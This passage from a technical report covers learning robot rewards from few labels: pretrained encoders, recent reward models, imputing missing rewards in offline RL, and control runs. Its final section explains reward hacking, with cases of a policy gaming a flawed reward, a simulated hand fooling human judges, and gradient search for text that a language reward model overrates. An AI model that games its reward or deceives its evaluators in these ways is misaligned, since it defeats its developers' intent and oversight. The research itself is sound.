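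### Four ways to use a pretrained model

Freezing the encoder and fitting only a small output network, called a head, takes the least compute. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a separate classifier this way for each task, with a small pretrained image network and a two-layer head that trains for 100 iterations. The operator labels the images by steering the robot through the task and pressing a button when the task is done. For some tasks, the team added examples that the classifier had got wrong.

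A head can read from any of several layers in a frozen encoder. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear heads to vision-language models to judge image descriptions. These models are pretrained on images and text and can answer questions about pictures. The best layer was always 4 to 12 layers below the top, and in one model it was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the last layer. Trying several layers takes little extra work, but the engineers should choose among them by cross-validation.

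Full fine-tuning continues training all the pretrained model's weights on the task's labels, which can bring out information that is hard to extract from the frozen features. When Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 curated comparisons, unfreezing the model raised accuracy by 11 points. When they trained on comparisons made automatically by altering one fact in a caption, the frozen model did as well as the fully tuned one. But with billions of adjustable weights, a fully tuned model can memorize a small set of labels and lose useful features in the process.

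Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a middle option between freezing the pretrained model and fine-tuning all its weights. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. That is still far more than 40 scores can determine, so LoRA also needs small steps and early stopping.

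Two studies of robot controllers suggest that small updates to a pretrained model are safer than large ones when data are scarce. In *FADA* (2026), low-rank updates reduced a simulated humanoid's errors by 12 to 15 percent in three tests, while full fine-tuning could overfit and make the controller worse. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that small updates to the image encoder improved precise placement and larger ones harmed it, most clearly with the smallest dataset, which had 500 demonstrations.

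The fourth option is a general reward model that someone else has trained on many robots and tasks. It needs no labels from the new robot or task, but it can also be fine-tuned. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both their general model Robometer and Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model they had built it from, on about 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures. They measured how well the final rewards ranked recordings by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is an unrelated one. The starting model affected the score far more than the tuning method did. Robometer scored 0.44 without tuning, 0.79 with low-rank fine-tuning and 0.80 with full fine-tuning, while Qwen3-VL scored only 0.07 and 0.10 with the same two methods.

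*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that a reward model for language could learn from fewer human comparisons after an extra round of training on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

For 40 kitchen scores, a frozen encoder with a ridge head is the natural first choice. An even simpler option is to use a general reward model. If r is its output for an episode, the engineers can fit y ≈ a + br to the expert's scores. This fit has only two unknowns, so the error from having few labels is about 0.02 in the example above. But it can correct only the scale of r, not how r ranks the episodes.

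### Recent robot reward models

The early robot encoders R3M (2022), VIP (2022) and LIV (2023) learned from videos of people. VIP and LIV could also provide rewards without task labels, based on how close an image was to the goal. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) object in *Rewarding DINO* that visual similarity does not always mean progress. Their model learns from rewards that a simulator computes.

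Four other projects from 2026 start from vision-language models. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on graded episodes, and *Large Reward Models* uses the order of video frames in place of labels. Chen's *RoboJev* tunes a model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, leaves the judging model unchanged and builds a method called VLMeg around it.

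| Model | Trained part | Labels used | Tested on | Policy trained on its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (January) | Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion weights, image encoder frozen | 45,072 graded episodes, many made automatically | 2,831 episodes with new task descriptions | Yes, two real tasks |
| Rewarding DINO (March) | Head on frozen image and text encoders | 169,018 simulator rewards from 770 episodes | New episodes of its 24 tasks, one unseen task | Yes, eight of its training tasks |
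| Large Reward Models (March) | Low-rank updates to Qwen3-VL, plus the image encoder for progress | No human scores, frame order in videos from 24 sources | Held-out frames and simulated tasks | Yes, in simulation and on four real tasks |
| RoboJev (October) | Low-rank updates to a model with 27 billion weights, image encoder frozen | 52,598 episodes, some labeled by other AI models | 862 episodes in three groups | No |
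| VLMeg (October) | Nothing in the judge, GPT-5.5, but a separate video generator | 3 to 5 successful videos per task, no scores | Policy training itself | Yes, 12 simulated and three real tasks |

None of the four trained models shows that 40 labels are enough to build such a predictor. Their labels come from other tasks, a simulator or other AI models. Even the head in Rewarding DINO, with layers of 4,096, 512, 64 and 8 units, is large for the kitchen example.

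Training reduced the average error of the larger RoboReward model from 0.89 to 0.67 grades on a 1-to-5 scale, or from 0.22 to 0.17 on the kitchen's scale. On one two-armed robot the error was still 1.39 grades. Lee and colleagues then used the model to improve a policy on a real arm, on two tasks that were not in its training data. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5 to 50 percent, compared with 75 percent using human rewards. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 percent, compared with 90 percent using human rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the size of the gap between the model's rewards and human rewards is uncertain, but the improvement over the starting policy is clear.

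The policies in Krack and colleagues' experiment received the true success signal as well as a bonus, γR̂(s′) − R̂(s), which is the discounted change in predicted reward from one state s to the next state s′. In theory, this bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, provided R̂ depends only on the true state. It helped on most tasks, which supports using predictions alongside a reliable success signal. The model also performed poorly on a new task. After it was trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one, its accuracy at picking the better of two moments fell from 93 to 51 percent, about the level of guessing. Part of the drop comes from the simulator's rewards for closing the drawer, which are almost all zero or one.

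In *Large Reward Models*, training reduced the average error in estimated progress from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames are spread evenly over the recordings, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.27. The model still separated good episodes from bad ones well. Using it as the reward in simulation raised policy success from 55.6 to 58.9 percent, compared with 60.7 percent under the simulator's own reward. The paper has only one training run for each reward, and results varied by 2 to 3 points between evaluations, so this gain could be partly chance.

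The results on real robots are stronger. The team collected 60 episodes per task, used predicted progress to select the best ones, and trained the policy to imitate them. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 47 to 62 percent for opening a drawer. When untuned Qwen3-VL provided the scores, success at opening the drawer fell to 18 percent. But for pulling a tissue from a box, success was slightly higher with the untuned model's scores than with the tuned model's, at 95 percent compared with 88.

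In the clearest example, RoboJev, training on labels helped mainly with tasks and robots that were in the training data. On new episodes from a robot setup it was trained on, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for the model it was built from. On the two tasks in that setup that were missing from the training data, its lead was only one episode out of 80. Chen found no benefit on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where RoboJev ranked a random success above a random failure 89 percent of the time and the original model did so 90 percent of the time. The average error of RoboJev's probabilities also rose from 3 percentage points to 15 on those recordings. Using such probabilities as rewards in a new setup therefore requires some labels from that setup to correct them.

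VLMeg relies even less on training. At the start of each episode, a video generator tuned on the few successful videos produces a video of the task being completed from the current starting position. VLMeg compares the robot's images with the end of that video. If any image is close enough, VLMeg shows GPT-5.5 the best match, the episode's first frame and the generated picture of success, and asks for a yes or no. In a test with a faucet, GPT-5.5 was right 100 percent of the time with the generated picture and 42 percent of the time without it.

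Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch and got better results with VLMeg than with RoboReward, Robometer and three other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. VLMeg also rewards the robot for following the generated video, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed. But when they removed the judge, some policies copied the arm's movements without completing the task. They also tuned one of the rival reward models on the same 3 to 5 videos, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Those videos showed only similar successes, so the model had no examples of failure to learn from.

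Results for RoboReward vary across these studies. It worked well in its developers' tests, but in *Large Reward Models* the policy trained on it fell from 55.6 to 53.4 percent. On Liu and colleagues' real robot, it had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and the policy did not improve reliably.

Good success detection doesn't guarantee that a reward model will lead to a high success rate either. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that an untuned vision-language model gives to the answer that the task is complete. With an 8-billion-weight model, it ranked a random success above a random failure 94 percent of the time on 279 recordings, compared with 93 percent for Robometer's trained success output. But in the simulated test in *Large Reward Models*, it led to a success rate of 51.1 percent, the lowest of the four reward models compared. That test used rewards throughout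 the episode, and a model can detect a finished task without giving sensible rewards for the steps before it.

### How large the saving is in practice

Plotting accuracy against the number of task labels, with and without pretraining, would directly show how many labels pretraining saves, but such learning curves are scarce. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) comes closest, with two points per curve. It compares Flamingo, an early vision-language model, with a smaller image network built for the purpose. Both learned to judge six robot tasks, once from tens of thousands of episodes per task and once from 100 to 200. With the smaller sets, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 6 points for Flamingo and 14 for the smaller network.

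With 100 to 200 episodes, Flamingo averaged 85 percent accuracy on three insertion tasks, compared with 76 percent for the smaller network. On three removal tasks, Flamingo averaged 81 percent and the smaller network 93 percent. Pretraining made accuracy less sensitive to the number of labels, but a specialized network could still be more accurate with few labels.

Liang and colleagues compared reward predictors with and without pretraining at a single data size. They trained Robometer, which uses a pretrained vision-language model, and a network without that model on the same 3,638 simulated recordings. On new tasks, Robometer's ranking score was 0.92 and the other network's was −0.14. The other network was also smaller and had a different design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

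Other studies vary the number of labels but always use a pretrained model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), policies learned most slowly when the reward predictor received 5 comparisons per batch, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) found that the source of the labels can matter more than their number. A language reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons from the project's own data was right on 73 percent of held-out comparisons, while one trained on 90,000 comparisons from another dataset was right on 69 percent.

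The kitchen engineers can roughly plot how the error changes with the number of labeled episodes by fitting the head to 10, 20 and 30 of the 40 episodes and measuring the error on the rest, averaged over many random splits. If the error is still falling at 30, more scores should help. If it has leveled off well above the expert's own inconsistency, the problem is more likely the features or the form of the head, and a different encoder or camera may help more than another day of scoring.

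## Filling in the missing rewards and training the policy

The engineers now have a reward predictor, for instance a ridge head on a frozen encoder, and 1,940 unscored kitchen episodes. Computing the missing rewards takes little work, but it is harder to make them comparable with the true ones and to choose a policy algorithm that tolerates errors in the predicted rewards.

### Writing the predictions into the data

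If D_L is the set of labeled episodes and D_U the set of unlabeled ones, the training data become

D = {(τ, y) for τ in D_L} ∪ {(τ, R̂(τ)) for τ in D_U}

The 60 labeled kitchen episodes keep the expert's scores, and the rest get predicted scores. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imputed Rewards* (Romeo and Bagdanov, 2024) does the same for the rewards of individual steps.

True and imputed rewards need to be assigned to steps in the same way. Suppose engineers place the expert's score at the last of 400 steps but use a predictor of step rewards for the unlabeled episodes. With a discount of 0.99, a score of 0.6 at the last step is worth only 0.011 at the start of the episode. The same 0.6 spread evenly over all steps is worth 0.147, or 13 times as much. Placing both at the last step removes this difference. Raising the discount to 0.999 also helps preserve the score, making 0.6 at the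 last step worth 0.40 at the start.

The predicted rewards also have to be on the same scale as the true scores. The ridge penalty can compress predictions towards the average, which gives a good unlabeled episode a lower reward than an equally good labeled one. The engineers can check for this by fitting y ≈ a + bR̂, where y is the true score and R̂ is the prediction from cross-validation. A slope b of 1.5 means that the predictions are too compressed, and a + bR̂ corrects them. The corrected predictions should still vary less than the true scores, because a good predictor outputs the average score of episodes with similar inputs. Stretching the predictions until the spreads match would exaggerate the predictor's errors.

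The alternative is to use predicted rewards for every episode, including the labeled ones. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) discards any true rewards and applies a squashing function to its estimates. The kitchen engineers would lose little by doing this, since only 60 of their 2,000 episodes have true scores. Using predictions everywhere is the simplest choice when rewards are learned from comparisons, because those rewards don't share a scale with the expert's scores. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) average the outputs of several such predictors, normalize the result and clip values above 10 to limit the influence of extreme predictions.

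A constant error matters when episodes can end early. If the predicted reward is 0.001 too high at every step, a 400-step episode gains 0.4 and a 200-step episode gains 0.2, so the robot may learn to clear the table slowly.

### Staying near the recordings or searching beyond them

Most policy algorithms use rewards to train a critic, the network that estimates future reward. They fit its value estimate Q(s, a) to r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An error in one reward therefore spreads to the value estimates of the steps leading up to it.

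Some algorithms are free to follow the highest estimate to actions that no recording contains, like D4PG, which failed with learned rewards on the arm tasks. In the online setting, the agent then tries those actions and the predictor has to score the results. Offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this aim as maximizing

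J(π) − αD(π, π_β)

where π_β is the policy that produced the recordings, D measures how far π has moved from it, and α sets the price of moving.

For a single decision with KL divergence as D, the best policy multiplies each action's recorded probability by exp(R̂/α) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recorded decisions is to sweep the dishes onto the floor, and the predictor mistakenly rates that action 0.5 above everything else. The new policy sweeps the dishes onto the floor 0.3 percent of the time with α = 0.5, 13 percent with α = 0.1, and 96 percent with α = 0.05. If no recording contained the sweep, its probability would stay at zero however large the error. Whether a predictor is accurate enough therefore depends on how closely the algorithm keeps the policy to the recorded behavior.

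Much of the evidence comes from experiments with two offline algorithms, TD3BC and IQL. TD3BC moves the policy towards actions with high value estimates but penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action. IQL estimates values from recorded actions only. Like CRR, it then imitates those actions selectively, giving each a weight of exp(βA), where the advantage A is how much better than usual the action is estimated to be. Zhou and Biyik use β = 3, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with zero advantage. If every reward is zero, all advantages are zero, so IQL weights all actions equally and becomes plain imitation.

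### Imputed rewards on nine locomotion datasets

Romeo and Bagdanov tested imputation on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. They used three simulated bodies that must run forward: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah. Each has three datasets: medium (recordings of a half-trained agent), medium-replay (everything an agent did while it was learning) and medium-expert (a mixture of medium and expert recordings). The reward predictor was a two-layer network, fitted by squared error to 1 percent of the transitions (single steps of an episode, each with its state, action and next state). Scores run from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert.

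| Training data | TD3BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| The labeled 1 percent alone | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| All transitions, 99 percent with imputed rewards | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| All transitions with true rewards | 75.3 | 77.0 |

These averages show a large gain, but labeling 1 percent of transitions can cover many more episodes than labeling 1 percent of episodes. A halfcheetah dataset of a million steps has 1,000 episodes. If 1 percent of its transitions, or 10,000 steps, are drawn at random for labeling, about ten come from each episode, whereas 1 percent of its episodes would be just ten episodes. The labels are also unusually easy to learn from, since the halfcheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The kitchen expert, by contrast, has given 40 scores for fitting, each covering 400 steps of camera images.

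Zhang and colleagues, who study which steps to label, also needed many labels. On a halfcheetah dataset of 200,000 steps, a policy trained on imputed rewards reached 95 percent of the full-reward score once they had labeled roughly 14,000 randomly chosen states, or about 7 percent. They also subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the predictions.

Another weakness of the comparison with the labeled 1 percent is that the run on those labeled episodes lacks 99 percent of the recorded behavior as well as 99 percent of the rewards. The rise from 9.2 to 68.5 therefore combines the benefits of more recordings and predicted rewards. Romeo and Bagdanov did not include a run on all the recordings with zeros for the missing rewards, which would separate the two effects.

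Plain imitation of all the recordings, which uses no rewards, scored 51.8 on average. IQL with imputed rewards had a lower average and did worse on six of the nine datasets. TD3BC with imputed rewards beat imitation on eight of the nine, which suggests that the predictions helped it. The comparison is imperfect because the imitation scores come from an earlier paper and the algorithms differ.

### Filling in zeros instead

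Yu and colleagues ran the experiment that is missing there. They shifted the reward scale so that the lowest possible reward was zero, then gave every unlabeled transition a reward of zero. They trained policies with CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

| Task, with labeled and unlabeled data | Labeled only | Zeros | Reward predictor | True rewards |
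|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert and random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, expert and medium | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| AntMaze, medium-sized maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Four door and drawer tasks, average | 33.4 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 59.4 |
| Closing a door, one of the four | 4.0 | 12.3 | 99.3 | 48.3 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. In the medium-sized maze, filling in the missing rewards with zeros worked about as well as using the true rewards, while using the reward predictor led to complete failure. Chaudhari and colleagues still used zero-filling as their default in 2025.

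Filling in zeros can work partly because it may leave the ranking of behaviors unchanged. If a share f of the transitions keep their true reward r and the rest get zero, the average reward is f·r. When f is the same for every kind of behavior, all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the best. If Romeo and Bagdanov drew their 1 percent at random, zeros should do well in their experiment, which makes the missing control even more important. The shrinkage would hardly affect TD3BC, which divides its value estimates by their average size.

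With few labels, f is the same only in theory. The expert has scored 3 percent of the kitchen episodes, and 20 of the 2,000 contain wine glasses. The chance that all 20 are unscored is a little over one half. If so, the robot's handling of wine glasses gets zero reward, however good it was. Shrinking every reward to 3 percent also has the same effect as making α 33 times larger, unless the engineers adjust α or rescale the rewards.

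Zeros also have the advantage that they never overestimate. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on how much performance a policy can lose, in which the contribution of wrong rewards is

Σ (d_β(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) · (r(s, a) − r̃(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

Here r̃ is the reward written into the data, and d_β and d_π are how often the recordings and the new policy take action a in state s. If the missing rewards are filled with zeros, r − r̃ is never negative. Where the new policy takes an action more often than the recordings did, d_β − d_π is negative, and the product reduces the loss. A reward predictor can overestimate rewards, and policy training favors the actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates. For those actions, both factors are negative, so their product increases the loss.

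The remaining reason is that an algorithm that stays close to its data will do well when most of the data come from an expert, largely regardless of the rewards. In one test with the hopper, the data included 10,000 labeled transitions from random behavior and a million unlabeled ones from an expert. The policy scored 95.9 when the unlabeled transitions were given zero reward, compared with 9.6 for the labeled data alone, even though the zeros did not indicate that the expert was good.

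Zero-filling fails when the extra data are poor and the labeled data are mediocre. With 10,000 labeled transitions from a half-trained hopper and a million unlabeled ones from random behavior, filling in zeros gave a score of 9.9, compared with 28.7 for the labeled data alone and 38.9 with true rewards. Yu and colleagues raised the score to 33.2, still using zeros as rewards, by keeping only the unlabeled transitions whose value estimates were high compared with the labeled ones.

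### Good policies from wrong rewards

The survival instinct study by Li and colleagues explains why offline algorithms can learn well from wrong rewards. Pessimistic algorithms assign low values to situations that the data do not cover, so the policy learns to stay in familiar ones until the end of the episode.

The hopper shows this clearly. Its recordings stop when it falls, so longer recordings are usually better, and Li and colleagues also removed the final falling step. A policy therefore has to keep the hopper upright to stay within the data. In the medium dataset, recorded episodes lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. A policy trained on the negated reward, which penalizes the hopper for being upright, kept it up for 998 steps, compared with 840 for the same algorithm trained on the same edited data with the true reward.

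The effect disappears when falling or failing doesn't end an episode. All halfcheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation there. They also tended to do worse than policies trained on true rewards on the hopper and walker2d medium-replay data, which contain many different ways to stay upright. Some of the good results benefited slightly from the true reward, because Li and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings for each wrong reward by the true scores of the resulting policies.

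If the kitchen episodes all last 400 steps and include broken dishes, the kitchen data resemble the halfcheetah data, and staying close to the data guarantees very little. If every recording in which something breaks were deleted, a pessimistic policy would tend to avoid breaking things whatever the rewards, though it might not clear the table.

### When a reward predictor earns its place

A reward predictor is most useful when the recordings contain many behaviors and only the reward shows which one is wanted. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on recordings of a ball traveling between random points in a maze. In the medium-sized maze, training on the true reward gave a score of 134.6. Training with every reward set to zero gave 34.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy.

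They then fitted reward predictors to 15 pairwise comparisons of short clips, simulated from the true reward. When they used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which clips to compare, the policy closed 86 percent of the gap between the random policy's score and the score of a policy trained on the true reward. With random comparisons, it closed 72 percent. In a related experiment, a policy trained on a person's comparisons learned to move the ball in circles around an open maze, although no recording contained a full lap. Filling in the missing rewards with zeros could not have produced this behavior, because nothing else in the data favored circling.

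On the hopper's medium dataset, by contrast, replacing every reward with the average reward slightly raised the return, from 1,152 to 1,193. A good policy there says nothing about the reward predictor. Shin and colleagues therefore measure how much a dataset depends on its rewards by

(J_true − J_best) / (J_true − J_worst)

where J_best and J_worst are the best and worst scores among average rewards, zero rewards and a random policy, and negative values count as zero. The medium-sized maze scores 86 percent and the hopper's medium dataset 0. They prefer to test learned rewards on datasets above 20 percent.

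Six of Romeo and Bagdanov's nine datasets appear in that comparison, and none scores above 12 percent. Shin and colleagues used an older algorithm that did poorly on some of these datasets even with true rewards, so the figures may understate how much rewards matter to a stronger algorithm. On the nine datasets, TD3BC with true rewards averaged 75.3 and imitation averaged 51.8, so there was room for a good predictor to help.

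The labeled data also have to resemble the unlabeled data. In Yu and colleagues' hopper and AntMaze tests, all the labels came from expert behavior, so the reward predictor had to score behavior absent from its training data. They suspect that it failed to generalize. A random sample that includes both good and bad episodes, like the one in the kitchen test, gives a predictor a better chance of generalizing. On the door-closing task, policies trained on predicted rewards even outperformed those trained on true rewards, though results with true rewards varied widely between runs.

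Fitting the labels better doesn't always lead to a better policy. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of fitting predictors to 60 comparisons on each of 12 D4RL tasks. The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out comparisons, but IQL policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well, matching or slightly trailing policies trained on the true reward.

Even a perfect predictor can't make up for missing recordings. For rewards and dynamics that are linear in known features, Zhang and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall by the sum of two terms. More labels can reduce only the term that depends on how uncertain the predictor is about the states the best policy would visit. The other term depends only on the recordings.

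### The control runs

Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones. To test imputed rewards, the engineers need five control runs, and every run that uses rewards needs the same policy algorithm.

| Control run | What happens to the 1,940 unlabeled episodes | What it means if this policy does as well as the predictor's |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled data only | The engineers leave them out | The unlabeled episodes added nothing |
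| Zero reward | Each gets a score of 0 | The extra recordings may have helped, but the predictions did not |
| Shuffled predictions | Each gets the predicted score of another episode, picked at random | It made no difference which episode got which score |
| Imitation | The policy copies them along with the labeled ones | The task needed no rewards |
| Full true reward | Each gets the expert's score | The predictor's errors cost little |

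Shuffling the imputed rewards keeps their average and spread and breaks only their connection to the episodes, so it is a stricter test than replacing them with zeros, which also changes their scale. If the predictor scores single steps, the engineers should swap the rewards of whole episodes. They should also repeat the shuffle several times, because one random assignment may happen to be good. Every run needs the same amount of tuning, and choosing settings by true scores that would be unavailable in practice gives all the runs an unfair advantage.

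The run with full true rewards is usually possible only in simulation, since in the kitchen the expert would have to score all 1,940 remaining episodes. Where it is available, it shows how much of the possible gain the predictor achieved:

(J_predictor − J_control) / (J_true − J_control)

The measured benefit of imputed rewards depends heavily on the baseline. In Romeo and Bagdanov's results, TD3BC with imputed rewards achieved 90 percent of the possible gain over training on the labeled 1 percent alone, but 71 percent of the possible gain over imitation. For IQL, the first figure is 57 percent and the second is negative.

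## How a policy comes to exploit the predictor's errors

A policy exploits its reward predictor when it gains predicted reward from the predictor's errors rather than from doing the task better. Researchers also call this reward hacking or overoptimization. The policy needs no information about the predictor to do this, because training reinforces any highly rated behavior, including behavior that is rated highly only because the predictor overestimates it. This can happen in five ways, and one training run may involve all of them.

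### Selecting the highest estimate

Suppose engineers have a set of equally good policies, and the predictor's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. If they keep the policy with the highest estimate, they are choosing the one with the highest error. On average, its estimate is too high by about 0.23 with 10 candidates, 0.38 with 100 and 0.49 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated, on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

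Usually the candidates do differ. If their true rewards X are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_X², and the errors have variance σ_Z², then a candidate with estimate x̂ has an expected true reward of

E[X | x̂] = μ + (x̂ − μ) · σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Z²)

With an average true reward of 0.4, a spread of 0.1 in true quality and the same error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.31. The best-looking of 100 candidates then has an estimate of about 0.85 and a true reward of about 0.54. With 1,000 candidates, the estimate is about 0.98 and the true reward about 0.58. Searching more candidates still improves the true reward, but by much less than it raises the estimate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that errors of this kind can never make the true reward fall, so any fall must have another cause.

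Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction corrects the forecast of the winner's value but doesn't change which option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, likewise finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose a good option or to estimate the value of the one chosen.

The bias can grow when engineers accept only changes that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change whose true harm equals the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Such a change looks like an improvement 16 percent of the time. If both values are 0.15, the estimate in those cases is too high by 0.23 on average, so the engineers see an average gain of 0.08 when the change actually causes a loss of 0.15.

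### Moving away from the labeled episodes

The labels describe the old policy's behavior, and training changes that behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this change. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward across the states and actions of a base policy. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy did.

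In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers and were rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gave no information about what would happen when cars did.

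People wrote that reward by hand, but a fitted predictor has the same weakness. If the predictor overrates a behavior that appears in none of the 40 labeled kitchen episodes, such as stacking plates on a chair, training will make the policy do it more often.

### Shortcuts in the labels

Some features correlate with success in the labeled episodes without causing it. Suppose 15 of the 40 episodes end with an empty table in the last camera frame. In 14 of them the robot cleared the table properly and scored 1, and in one it swept the dishes onto the floor and scored 0. A predictor that uses only the last frame gives all 15 a score of 0.93. A policy that always sweeps the dishes onto the floor would still get a predicted score of 0.93, although its true score is 0.

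In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a simulated hand trained on human judgments learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging it were fooled, so even a predictor that matched their judgments perfectly would have rewarded this behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, including some that exploited flawed rewards. It describes how a cleaning robot rewarded for little visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

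For language models, answer length is a familiar shortcut. Long answers are often more informative, so a predictor may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues saw trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimization in that study and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known shortcut leaves others in place.

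### Following the gradient

A learning algorithm can find errors that random testing would miss. Suppose a linear predictor has 1,000 features and each weight is off by about 0.01. Moving an episode's features one unit in a random direction changes the prediction error by about 0.01. Moving them one unit in the worst direction changes it by 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. A random direction practically never comes close to that. An algorithm that follows the gradient of the predicted reward moves partly in the worst direction at every step, because the gradient includes the errors in the weights.

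The policy algorithm D4PG follows the predictor's gradient indirectly, through a critic trained on the predicted rewards. Other algorithms never compute the predictor's gradient and only make highly rated samples more likely. They can still move the policy far from where it started, because each update builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues contrast this with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. This method stays close to the original policy because all n answers come from it.

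In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradient search to look for text that a reward model with 7 billion weights would score extremely high, because sampling rarely reaches such extremes. The search raised the reward from 0.33, the average for ordinary answers, to 2.24. But the language model was so unlikely to write the resulting text that a policy producing it even 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, for an average gain in reward of about 0.02. Training with a KL penalty therefore gives a policy little incentive to produce such text, but without the penalty nothing discourages it.

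### Collecting a small error many times

If the predictor scores single steps, small errors can add up. A perfect 400-step kitchen episode is worth 1, so its average step earns 0.0025. Independent errors of 0.002 per step mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.04. But if the robot finds a position where the predictor is always 0.002 too high and stays there, the errors add 0.8 to its predicted total over 400 steps.

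Krack and colleagues used a bonus that is harder to exploit, the change in predicted reward from one state to the next. With no discounting, the bonuses along a path that returns to its starting state add up to zero, so the robot gains nothing by going in circles. It can still gain by ending the episode in a state where the predicted reward is too high.

Small changes in behavior add up in the same way. With a KL divergence of 0.01 at every step, the total over 400 steps is 4, which is enough for something that happened in 1.8 percent of the old episodes to happen in all of the new ones. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy because the stand-in reward counts the price of insulin. The patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

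### How a small average error can allow a large loss

A low error on the recordings guarantees a good policy only under a strong condition. Let ε be the predictor's mean absolute error on the recordings, and suppose that neither the new policy nor the best one produces any kind of episode more than C times as often as the recordings do. The mean error on each policy's own episodes is then at most Cε, and the new policy falls short of the best one by at most

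2Cε

If a policy always does something found in 1 of 1,000 recordings, C is 1,000. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the engineers would need an average error below 0.00005, which is far too small for 20 calibration episodes to confirm. If the policy does something that no recording contains, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Suppose the predictor is exactly right on 98 percent of the recordings and outputs 1 on the other 2 percent, where the true score is 0. Its average error is only 0.02. If the policy can learn to produce the behavior in those 2 percent every time, and no other behavior has a higher predicted score, training may lead to the worst case, a policy with a predicted score of 1 and a true score of 0.

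Regularization can cause such errors even if the form of the predictor is right. Suppose that in one of the 40 labeled episodes, the robot grips hard and cracks a glass, which lowers the score by 0.8. If the other weights are correct, ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates that gripping hard lowers the score by only 0.4. If a hard grip also lets the robot clear more dishes, which raises the score by 0.5, the predicted net effect of gripping hard is +0.1, while the true net effect is −0.3. The underestimate adds only 0.004 to the average squared error on the labeled episodes.

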